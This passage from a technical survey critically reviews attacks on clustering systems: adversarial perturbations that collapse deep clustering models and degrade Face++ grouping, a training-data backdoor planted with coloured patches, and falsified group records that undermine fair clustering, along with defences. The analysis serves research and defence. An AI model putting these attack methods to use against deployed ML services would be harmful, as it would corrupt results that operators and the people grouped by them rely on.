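A deep clustering model does not change once deployed, so unlike a conventional algorithm, it does not regroup the data after every change. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) developed what they describe as the first black-box attack on such models, then used it against Face++.

This makes the search easier, because the cluster boundaries stay still, a query costs one pass through a network, and the model may return membership scores. But the attacker loses spill-over. In the tests on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a model called SPICE put 94% of the images in the right cluster before the attack and 16% after it. If the attacker had altered only a tenth of the images, overall accuracy would have fallen to about 86%. (Accuracy here means the share of correct assignments when each cluster is paired with one true class in the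 most favourable way.)

### Pushing an image away from its own scores

An attack on a classifier usually starts from the true label. Here the attacker has no true labels and uses the model's original scores instead. Let M be the list of scores that the model C returns for an unaltered image x. The problem is to

maximise ‖M − C(x + δ)‖ over the perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. This assumes that the original cluster was right, which is reasonable only if the model works well.

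Suppose a model with ten clusters gives an image a score of 1 for one cluster and 0 for the rest. The distance reaches its maximum of 1.41 when the model gives a different cluster a score of 1. The image can switch clusters at a distance of 0.71, when two clusters tie at 0.5, but it can also stay in its old cluster up to 0.95, when the scores are spread almost evenly over all ten. A large distance therefore usually means the image has switched, but a moderate one may not.

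Even switching samples to another cluster doesn't always harm the clustering. If the attack sends every cat to the dog cluster and every dog to the cat cluster, the objective is at its maximum, but the groups and the NMI are unchanged. Chhabra and colleagues argue in their appendix that attacks designed for classifiers may fail on clustering for this reason, but the argument also applies to their own objective. They reply that their objective favours the least likely cluster. This is true, because when a sample is assigned to cluster j with full confidence, the squared distance is ‖M‖² − 2Mⱼ + 1, which is largest when Mⱼ, the original score for cluster j, is smallest. But if the model was confident at the start, the scores for all the other clusters are close to zero, and the objective barely distinguishes between them.

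### One network that makes all the perturbations

Solving this problem separately for every image would take many queries per image. Chhabra and colleagues instead train a neural network, the generator G, that takes any image and outputs a perturbation for it. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator learns to tell altered images from originals, and D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is an original. Training uses three quantities, each averaged over the images:

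attack = ‖M − C(x + G(x))‖

limit = min{ε − ‖G(x)‖, 0}

realism = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

The discriminator's training maximises the following sum, and the generator's minimises it:

realism − α × attack − β × limit

The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. The limit term is zero for perturbations shorter than ε and negative for longer ones, so subtracting it penalizes the longer ones. This penalty is softer than the constraint in the original problem. With the weights used against SPICE, α = 10 and β = 1, exceeding the limit improves the objective if realism stays the same and each extra unit of length adds more than 0.1 to the distance between the scores.

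The attack also caps the change to each pixel value, at 0.22 for SPICE on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 0.22 produces a perturbation of length 12.2. The published ε is 12.04, so a perturbation that reaches it must change almost every value by almost the maximum. The appendix by Chhabra and colleagues gives ε for SPICE on STL-10 as 104.04 in one place and 32.04 in another. An STL-10 image has 27,648 values and the cap there is 0.2, so no perturbation can be longer than 33.3, and 32.04 must be the correct figure.

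How visible these changes are depends on the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.22 is more than a fifth of the range and easy to see. If the cap applies after the rescaling that image networks usually need, the change is about a twentieth of the range. The second reading fits better with the researchers' statement that people cannot tell the altered images from the originals.

### How the generator could learn from a black box

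To train the generator in the normal way, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each weight affects the attack term. That effect is a product of three factors: how the term depends on the scores, how the scores depend on the image, and how the image depends on the weight. The attacker can calculate the first and last, but the middle factor is the gradient of the target model, which a black-box attacker does not have.

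*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), which inspired this design, solves the problem for classifiers by training a local copy of the target and using the copy's gradients. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of MNIST images and 80% of CIFAR-10 images when the copy kept training alongside the generator, but on 30% and 10% when the copy was trained only once beforehand.

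Chhabra and colleagues mention no local copy in their main experiments. In their appendix, they call the attack derivative-free but do not explain how the generator learns without the target's gradient. They count one query per batch of images at each training step, compared with two for SPSA, an attack that estimates a gradient from the difference between two queries. A single value per step gives at best a very noisy estimate of how thousands of pixels affect the scores. They also ran the target models themselves in PyTorch, a software library that by default calculates gradients through every network involved. The generator most likely learned from the target's gradients, although they do not say this in the paper or the appendix.

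If so, the attacker in the main experiments had full access to the model during training. The results would still show that the models are fragile, but the query counts would only be counts of training steps, and an attacker without that access might need far more queries. The better evidence about black-box attackers would come from the transfer tests and Face++, where the attacker trains the generator on one model and uses it against another.

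### Collapse into a few clusters

The tests covered six models. Contrastive Clustering (CC) trains a network to represent two randomly altered copies of an image similarly and put them in the same cluster. MiCE, NNM, SCAN and SPICE also learn from unlabelled images in related ways. RUC, an add-on used here with SCAN, is meant to resist attacks. For each model and dataset, Chhabra and colleagues trained a generator and used it to alter every image in the test set. The table gives NMI with the true classes before and after the attack.

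| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.03 | 0.76 → 0.03 |
| MiCE | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| NNM | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.70 → 0.22 |
| SCAN | 0.71 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.10 | 0.67 → 0.16 |
| SPICE | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.14 |
| RUC | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.25 |

The altered images mostly ended up in a few clusters. With SPICE on STL-10, 99% of the cats stayed in the cat cluster, and most of the other images moved there too. No more than 17% of any other class stayed in the correct cluster. This explains why NMI fell so far, even though swapping whole clusters would have satisfied the objective without lowering NMI. The objective doesn't reward a collapse into a few clusters. The collapse may happen because one kind of pattern pushes almost any image into the same cluster, which is easier for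 a generator to learn than a different pattern for each class.

The 12% accuracy in the results table for CC on STL-10 is uncertain. A chart in the main paper roughly matches it, showing every altered image in one cluster, which would mean an accuracy of 10%. But a chart in the appendix, labelled with the noise limit of the reported attack, shows about 66% of the images still in the right clusters. The way clusters are paired with classes can't explain the difference, because the accuracy score already uses the most favourable pairing. The charts may come from different training runs. Chhabra and colleagues report no variation in these results, reasoning that a trained generator always gives the same output for the same image, but a second generator trained from scratch could do better or worse.

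### What "minimal" means in queries

Chhabra and colleagues call the number of queries minimal and report between 2,150 and 11,360 per attack. Each query is a batch of 256 images. The next table converts these counts to millions of images submitted.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| MiCE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| NNM | 0.59 | 2.91 | 1.19 |
| SCAN | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
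| SPICE | 0.59 | 1.93 | 0.59 |
| RUC | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.87 |

The attack on SPICE took about 590,000 submissions, a huge number for someone who wants to alter a few photographs. GuidedRay, the label-only attack on classifiers, used at most 5,000 queries per image. The total is more reasonable for an attacker with many images, because the generator needs no more queries once it is trained. Spread over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it comes to about 59 submissions per image. A commercial service would still have to accept more than half a million images from one customer, whereas limits on Face++ led the same researchers to send only 280 images per test.

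The attacker could often stop much earlier. In an appendix test, Chhabra and colleagues limited the attack to 400 batches, or 102,400 images. On CIFAR-10 this lowered SPICE's NMI to 0.24, almost the same as the 0.23 after 2,320 batches. On STL-10 the shorter attack was clearly weaker, leaving an NMI of 0.32 compared with 0.14 after the longer one.

That test was meant to compare the generator with SPSA, which did much less damage. Even when SPSA used the model's predicted clusters in place of true labels, it only lowered SPICE's NMI on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.64. The comparison favours the generator, though. SPSA works on each image separately, so if the 400 batches covered all 10,000 test images, it had only about five steps per image. One attack's noise limit applied to the total length of the perturbation, and the other's to the largest change to a pixel. If the generator used the model's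 gradients, it also had information that SPSA lacked.

### Which models share a weakness

Chhabra and colleagues tested whether the attacks transfer between models by altering images to fool one model and then giving them to the other five. The table shows each target model's accuracy on STL-10.

| Images altered to fool | CC | MiCE | NNM | SCAN | SPICE | RUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (originals) | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
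| CC | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| MiCE | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| NNM | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| SCAN | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| SPICE | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| RUC | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is more reliable than the NMI charts in the main paper. For CIFAR-100 and STL-10, those charts appear to have the sources and targets swapped for every model except RUC. In the STL-10 chart, for example, CC's NMI rises from 0.76 on the original images to 0.85 on images altered to fool SPICE, although its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.55.

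Chhabra and colleagues describe transfer as high overall, but it varies widely. Images altered to fool CC hardly affect SPICE or RUC. On CIFAR-10, CC's accuracy stays at 0.79 whichever of the other five models the attacker used. Transfer from SCAN to RUC is strong, as expected, since RUC is an add-on to SCAN.

Some of the variation may come from the size of the perturbations, because each source model had its own limit. On STL-10, the limit per pixel was 0.03 for CC, 0.12 for SCAN, 0.15 for MiCE, 0.2 for NNM and SPICE, and 0.25 for RUC. The images from the three sources with the largest limits also did the most widespread damage. Noise just strong enough to fool a fragile model may be too weak to fool a more robust one, so separating the effect of perturbation size from that of the source model would require a test with equal limits.

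### Defences that let most altered images through

RUC adds altered images to the model's training so that the model learns to ignore small changes. Its developers took their methods for altering images from work on classifiers. Chhabra and colleagues trained a generator specifically against RUC, and its NMI fell to about 0.25 on all three datasets. RUC did make the attack harder. On STL-10 the noise limit was 38.3, compared with 19.6 for SCAN without RUC, and NMI still ended slightly higher with RUC. Chhabra and colleagues suggest retraining models on the output of their own generators, but did not test this.

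They also tried SSD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal images look like. They altered a random half of the test images and counted how many of the altered images SSD flagged. On average, it caught 11.7% on CIFAR-10, 19.4% on CIFAR-100 and 11.7% on STL-10. The rates ranged from 0.9% for images made to fool RUC on CIFAR-10 to 37.6% for those made to fool NNM on CIFAR-100.

The appendix mentions a cutoff at the 95th percentile, which would normally mean that the detector, SSD, also flags about 5% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, SSD caught about 5% of the images made to fool CC, SCAN and SPICE. If the cutoff works as usual, that is no better than flagging 5% of images at random.

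A simpler detector may have done better than Chhabra and colleagues concluded. They used an older deep clustering model to compress MNIST digits to ten numbers each, mixed 60,000 originals with 60,000 altered images, and looked for outliers using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies. The detector caught 12,000 altered images in one experiment and 11,981 in another, about 20% of them each time, and they counted this as a failure. But 12,000 is exactly a tenth of the 120,000 images, and many outlier detectors flag a tenth of the data by default. If this one did, every image it flagged in the first experiment was altered, as were all but 19 in the second. Setting it to flag more images might have caught many more of the altered ones.

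### The attack on Face++

A Face++ customer creates an album, uploads photographs and asks the service to group them by person. Because the service returns only group numbers, Chhabra and colleagues could not train a generator on its output. They trained a CC model as a surrogate, trained a generator to fool that model, and sent the altered faces to Face++.

The faces came from the Extended Yale Face B dataset, which the paper describes as having 28 people with 500 images each. Each test used ten random images of each person, 280 in total, and Face++ grouped the originals and the altered versions. Averaged over ten random selections, NMI was about 0.97 for the originals and about 0.62 for the altered versions.

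The paper used the answers from Face++ only to measure the attack's effect, not to improve the perturbations, so the attack itself needed no queries to the service. This is the clearest black-box result in the paper. It also means that an attacker who could learn from the service's answers might do more damage.

The surrogate's training data gave the attacker a great advantage. It included the whole dataset, with the 280 test images and hundreds of others of the same people. Someone who wants to disrupt a stranger's photo album would rarely have such a collection.

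Despite all this data, the surrogate clustered the faces poorly. According to the appendix, its NMI was only 0.30 before the attack and 0.14 after it, and its accuracy before the attack was 18%. The objective assumes that the original clusters are mostly right, which was not the case here. In the transfer tests, images made to fool CC also barely affected the two best models. It is therefore surprising that the attack worked so well on Face++.

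One possible reason is that the perturbations were large. Chhabra and colleagues list the noise limits for their other experiments but not for this one. They also did not test random noise of the same size, so the drop could partly reflect how Face++ handles degraded photographs in general. That would still be a weakness, but an attacker could exploit it without a surrogate or a generator.

An NMI of 0.62 is worse than it sounds, because randomly dividing the 280 images into 28 groups of ten would give an average NMI of about 0.37. But the score is too high to fit the collapse that the paper describes, in which most altered faces joined the clusters of the same two people (83 of 100 in the appendix's examples). If all 280 images had been put in two clusters, NMI could have been at most 0.34 by the researchers' formula. The average album must have kept much more of its structure than these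 examples suggest.

Face++ also differs from the frozen models in that it groups an album as a whole, so altering one face might change how it groups the others. Because the researchers altered every image, their results cannot show whether this happens. The answer would matter to someone who controls only a few photographs in a shared album.

The test shows how the service behaved in or before 2022. Customers cannot see the model behind it, and its operator can replace that model at any time, so only a new test would show whether the attack still works.

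### A backdoor planted during training

All these attacks alter only the inputs to a trained model. HBDCC, the 2026 backdoor attack from *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, also alters the training data. The attacker pastes a trigger, a small coloured patch, onto some of the training images. Developers often collect unlabelled images from the internet, so the attacker may only have to publish patched images online.

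The training method creates the weakness. Contrastive models learn to give similar representations to two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the same image. If the patch survives in both copies, the model can easily match them by the patch, so it learns to rely on it. Images with the same patch then get similar representations. A second part of the training makes cluster assignments consistent between copies, which leads the model to put these images in the same cluster.

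The study describes a white-box attacker, who knows the model and how it is trained, and a black-box attacker, who knows neither and trains a surrogate on similar data. This distinction matters little for the attack it tests, because the method for making and placing patches doesn't depend on the target model. Each patch starts as a random 4 × 4 grid of colours, which is enlarged and pasted at a random position. The attacker submits no queries before the attack, but must be able to alter training images and later add patches to new ones.

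The main experiments used CC on three sets of photographs: ImageNet-10 (ten varied classes), ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) and STL-10. The table gives the poisoned model's NMI on normal images and on images with a patch.

| Share of training images altered | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 → 0.79 | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.71 → 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.86 → 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.06 | 0.69 → 0.44 |
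| 20% | 0.87 → 0.37 | 0.41 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.14 |

Patches barely affected a model trained on clean data, whose NMI on ImageNet-10 fell from 0.862 to 0.856. The damage in the table therefore comes from what the poisoned model learned. The same procedure also worked against three other contrastive models with 10% of ImageNet-10 altered, but the effect varied widely. NMI fell from 0.85 to 0.23 for VTCC and from 0.89 to 0.72 for PCLC.

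The study also reports accuracy, which fell even more sharply, to 9.3% on STL-10 with 5% of the images altered. With ten clusters and ten classes, however, the best pairing of clusters with classes always gives at least 10%. The researchers probably kept the pairing from the normal images. In that case, a class that moved as a group to another cluster would count as entirely wrong. NMI does not depend on the pairing, and it shows that the STL-10 images kept part of their grouping.

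According to the study, the attacker has no access to labels, but its most damaging experiments gave each class its own patch in training and then put other classes' patches on the test images. An attacker would have to recognise the classes to do this, which is easy for ten kinds of object but harder for 15 breeds of dog. On ImageNet-10, NMI fell to 0.75 when only one class was poisoned and to 0.56 when all classes were.

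As a defence, the researchers retrained the poisoned model for 50 rounds on a hand-checked tenth of the dataset to imitate a clean model. This raised NMI on patched ImageNet-10 images from 0.56 to 0.79. But the clean model had to be trained without any poisoned images, and a defender who had such a model could use it instead.

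## Attacking the fairness of a clustering

An organisation may use clusters to decide who sees an advertisement or which loan applicants get the same terms. If one cluster consists mostly of people of one race or sex, the organisation's decisions about that cluster mainly affect them. Fair clustering algorithms try to prevent this by giving every cluster roughly the same mix of protected groups as the whole dataset. These algorithms need a record of each person's group, which an attacker can falsify without changing the features that the earlier attacks perturb.

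### Balance

Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, state the usual requirement as a pair of limits. For every cluster i and every group h,

lₕ ≤ (members of group h in cluster i) / (size of cluster i) ≤ uₕ

where lₕ and uₕ lie just below and just above the group's share of the whole dataset. If group A makes up 30% of the data, each cluster should be close to 30% A.

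*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2018) introduced balance, a score for the fairness of a clustering. With two groups, the balance of a cluster is the smaller group's count in that cluster divided by the larger's, and the balance of a clustering is that of its worst cluster. Suppose a dataset has 30 people from group A and 70 from group B, and an algorithm puts 10 As and 40 Bs in one cluster and 20 As and 30 Bs in another. The clusters score 0.25 and 0.67, so the clustering scores 0.25. No clustering of these people can score above 30/70, or 0.43, and a cluster with only one group scores 0. A later version compares each group's share of a cluster with its share of the dataset, so a clustering scores 1 whenever every cluster has the same proportions as the dataset. Under that version, the example scores 0.67, because A makes up 20% of the first cluster and 30% of the dataset.

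*Fair Clustering with Clusterlets* (2025) notes that most work on fair clustering relies on some form of balance. Most of the algorithms build the fairness requirement into the clustering itself. Others adjust the finished clusters or prepare the data first, for example by forming small balanced sets called fairlets and then clustering those.

### Adding points to an algorithm that ignores groups

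Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2021) describe their attack in *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms* as the first of this kind. It is a white-box attack on k-median, which picks k of the data points as centres to minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre. The attacker knows the data, the algorithm and everyone's group, and can add points. The added points belong to no group, and balance is measured only on the original people.

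The attacker first looks for k data points that would give the lowest balance if they were the centres, swapping points in and out as long as the balance falls. The attacker then adds copies of those points. Each copy costs nothing if its location is a centre and adds to the total distance if it is not, so with enough copies k-median chooses the attacker's centres. The attack reduced balance, in the version with a maximum of 1, to zero in every case where it was not zero already:

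| Data (protected groups) | Clusters | Balance before | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers (marital status) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.2%, about 100 |
| Bank customers | 3 | 0.30 | 2.9%, about 1,300 |
| Bank customers | 4 | 0.28 | 4.2%, about 1,900 |
| Credit card holders (education) | 2 | 0.86 | 0.7%, about 200 |
| Credit card holders | 3 | 0.76 | 1.0%, about 300 |
| Credit card holders | 4 | 0.46 | 3.0%, about 900 |
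| Adults in a census sample (race) | 2 | 0.57 | 6.0%, about 600 |

A balance of zero may be less serious than it sounds, because it only means that at least one cluster contains nobody from at least one group, which can easily happen in a cluster of three people. The paper doesn't give the cluster sizes, so the table doesn't show how many people the attack affected. For census adults with three or four clusters, the balance was already zero before the attack. The added points are exact copies of a few rows, so a defender could find them by looking for duplicates, at least in the credit card data, which has 23 features.

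k-median makes no attempt to be fair, so these results concern fairness that existed by luck. The paper leaves open whether the added points would also defeat a fair algorithm. It also dismisses attacks that alter group labels as a trivial "label-spoofing" problem with no connection to clustering.

### Falsifying the group records

Two years later, Chhabra, Li, Mohapatra and Liu (2023) built a black-box attack on just those labels, in *Robust Fair Clustering*. It is not trivial, because a fair algorithm takes the group records as input and false records can change who ends up in which cluster. The attacker controls the records of a minority of the people. If X is the data, G_A the controlled records, G_D the remaining ones and f the fair clustering algorithm, the attacker's problem is to

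minimise φ(f(X, G_D ∪ G_A)) over the possible values of G_A

where φ is a fairness score such as balance. The score has to use genuine group memberships. Otherwise the attacker could lower it just by relabelling people, without moving anybody.

In a small example, eight people have one feature each, and a fair version of k-means divides them into two clusters. It returns the split with the lowest squared error among those in which both clusters exactly match the recorded proportions of A and B.

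| Feature value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Cluster with true records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falsified records | **A** | A | B | A | B | A | B | **B** |
| Cluster with falsified records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The obvious split of the true records is also perfectly fair, with a balance of 1 and a squared error of 10. After the attacker changes two records, the left side appears to have three As and one B, and the right side one A and three Bs. The algorithm therefore swaps the people at 3 and 7 to even out the numbers. Cluster 1 then actually contains one A and three Bs, and cluster 2 contains three As and one B. The true balance falls to 0.33 and the squared error rises to 58.

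An auditor who used the falsified records would find two As and two Bs in each cluster and report a balance of 1. The auditor could not detect the attack from the totals either, because the records still show four As and four Bs. Ordinary k-means, which does not use the records, would have kept the original fair clusters.

The attack's success depends heavily on which records the attacker changes. There are 28 ways to change two of the eight records, and only three of them lower the true balance: the pair in the table, both Bs at 0 and 2, and both As at 8 and 10. A random choice would succeed 11% of the time, while an attacker with query access could try every pair. But with 100 controlled records and two groups, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the attacker needs a better search.

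### A search made for yes-or-no choices

*Code for the ICLR'23 paper*, the repository released with the 2023 attack, relies on a toolbox called ZOOpt. Its core method is RACOS, which Yu, Qian and Hu (2016), in *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification*, designed for functions whose only available information is their value at chosen points. With two groups, each controlled record is one binary choice, and RACOS works as follows:

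1. Draw a batch of random sets of labels (100 by default) and score each one with a query.
2. Mark the best set as good and all the others as bad.
3. Start with every label free. Pick a label at random and fix it to its value in the good set. Repeat until none of the bad sets agrees with all the fixed labels.
4. Keep fixing randomly chosen labels until at most one remains free.
5. With probability 0.95, draw a new candidate that agrees with the fixed labels. Otherwise draw one completely at random.
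6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 to fill a new batch, score it and return to step 2.

Suppose the best labels for four people are ABBA, and the bad sets are ABBB, BABA and BBAB. Fixing the fourth label to A rules out ABBB and BBAB. Fixing the first label to A then rules out BABA. If the method next fixes the third label to B, only the second label is free, so the new candidate is either ABBA again or AABA.

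RACOS suits group records because it only requires checking whether two labels are the same, and a person's recorded group can't change by a small amount. The fitted surface in the single-point attack and the push towards a centroid in the genetic search both need numbers that can be raised or lowered.

At the method's default settings, apart from the 5% of random draws, each candidate differs from the best of the last batch in at most one label, and nearly half or more of all candidates are exact repeats. An attacker can avoid repeating those queries by storing earlier answers, provided the clustering algorithm always returns the same clusters for the same input. ZOOpt also includes a sequential version of RACOS. In *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2025), Han et al. sped up this version by adding a random step that shrinks the search region,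 and tested the result on artificial functions and on tuning language models.

Yu, Qian and Hu prove that methods of this type can need only a moderate number of queries, but the proof puts a condition on the objective. If h is the number of labels in which a candidate x differs from the best solution x*, there must be positive constants such that

L₂ h^β₂ ≤ F(x) − F(x*) ≤ L₁ h^β₁

The guarantee requires that any wrong label make the score worse than the optimum, by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels. The eight-person example breaks this condition because three different sets of false records are equally good. Balance has the same flat stretches and jumps as the scores in earlier attacks, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover real cases.

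Their experiments are more encouraging for an attacker. One used RACOS to divide items into two groups, with one binary variable per item, so as to minimize an objective. RACOS reached the lowest average value on four of five datasets, which ranged from 208 to 1,000 items, and a genetic algorithm did slightly better on the fifth. Each run evaluated the objective 30 times per item, or 30,000 times for the largest dataset. That objective was a formula a computer can evaluate quickly, whereas an attacker would have to run a fair clustering algorithm for each evaluation.

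### Three fair algorithms under attack

Chhabra, Li and colleagues attacked three algorithms. Fair K-Center minimises the largest distance between any point and its centre, subject to limits on the group shares. Fair Spectral Clustering adds a fairness requirement to spectral clustering, and Scalable Fairlet Decomposition is a faster way of building fairlets. The researchers found that changing a small share of the records made the results of all three much less fair. They also measured NMI and accuracy against the true classes, since an attack on fairness can also reduce clustering quality, as it does in the example.

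The experiments used four image collections: MNIST-USPS, Office-31, Digits and Yale. In MNIST-USPS, the "protected group" is which of two collections a handwritten digit came from. This is a convenient test, but the two groups don't correspond to people who face discrimination, and real protected groups may be distributed differently in the data.

Ponticelli, Loos and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Robust Fair Clustering"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the findings. Their poster, *Reproducing "Robust Fair Clustering"*, describes tests of Fair K-Center on three further datasets with real sensitive features (faces, student records and the Dutch census). They also ran separate attacks on balance and entropy, a second fairness score, and measured how each attack affected the other score. Independent replications are rare in this field, and this one makes the basic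 finding considerably more credible.

Duppala and colleagues object that the 2023 paper doesn't specify how an attacker comes to control a particular set of people, and that its experiments chose the set at random. In the example, an attacker given two random records could do damage in only three of 28 cases, while one who could choose the two records could always do damage. The experiments may therefore understate the damage that an attacker who chooses the records could do.

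### Consensus as a defence

The 2023 paper also proposes a defence, Consensus Fair Clustering (CFC). Consensus clustering combines many clusterings of the same data into one. CFC first builds a co-association matrix, which records the fraction of these clusterings that put each pair of items in the same cluster. It then treats the matrix as a graph and trains a neural network to represent each item so that the resulting clusters are both fair and faithful to the graph.

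The repository lists a package for consensus k-means among its requirements. Because k-means doesn't use group records, falsified records can't affect the first stage if it consists only of k-means runs. In the eight-person example, every run that found the best split would put the people at 0, 1, 2 and 3 together, regardless of their group records. The ensembles of ordinary clusterings that the genetic search defeated lacked this protection because that attacker altered the features themselves.

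The attacker keeps some influence over the second stage, which still needs group records to make the clusters fair. Chhabra, Li and colleagues found that CFC was highly robust to their attack and that its clustering quality sometimes improved afterwards. Ponticelli and colleagues confirmed the robustness. But both studies tested CFC against the attack it was designed to resist. Nobody appears to have tested an attacker who knows how CFC works and chooses records to mislead the second stage, or one who alters features and group records together. CFC also has no proven limit on the damage an attack can do.

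*Towards Fair Representation* (2025) studies fair consensus clustering as a theoretical problem. It looks for the fair clustering closest to an existing one, first adjusting the clusters to make them balanced. This method could replace the neural network with a step that is easier to analyse, but it takes the groups as given and does not account for false records.

### Planning for a limited number of false records

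For the k-centre problem, Duppala and colleagues instead have the operator state how many records in each group might be wrong. Their algorithm then looks for clusters that would be fair under every possible combination of those errors, regardless of who caused them or which records they affect. The solution has a worst-case guarantee that allows a bounded violation of the group limits.

The guarantee becomes less precise as the number of possible false records grows. Suppose a cluster of 200 people has 60 recorded members of group A, or 30%. If at most ten records in the dataset are wrong, in either direction, the true share is between 25% and 35%. If 100 could be wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and no useful guarantee is possible for a cluster of that size. The method therefore protects well against scattered errors or a few people who lie, but poorly against an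 attacker who controls 100 of a dataset's 1,000 records.

Other recent algorithms aim for stricter fairness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, match up the protected groups before placing the cluster centres and report nearly perfect fairness. That fairness is relative to the recorded groups. In the example, the strict rule made the algorithm swap two people, and a looser rule that allowed three As and one B would have left the clusters unchanged. *Fairis* (2026) argues that when several parties train a model together, a rule that enforces fairness gives attackers something new to exploit. The same appears true of clustering, though nobody seems to have run the 2023 attack on these newer methods.

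### Getting at the records

Records of group membership can be wrong or missing for ordinary reasons. Duppala and colleagues mention people who report a more favourable group, advertisers who predict membership with a model, and lenders who may not be allowed to collect it. An attacker could exploit each of these in a different way.

Someone with write access to the database, such as an employee or an intruder, can change the group records directly. But that person may also be able to change the features, which would make the attacks in earlier sections possible too. Altering only the group records makes most sense when they come from a separate source, such as a voluntary survey. People who misreport their own group each control one record, so they would need to coordinate and know in advance which of them should lie. If a model predicts the groups, the attacker has to alter that model's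 inputs, which may be the same features that the algorithm clusters.

Besides being able to change records, the attacker needs the full data, everyone's cluster assignments and many queries, as in the genetic search. The attacker also needs enough correct group records to calculate the fairness score. An operator who has a second source for even some of the group records, such as an earlier survey of the same people, can compare the two and look for changes.
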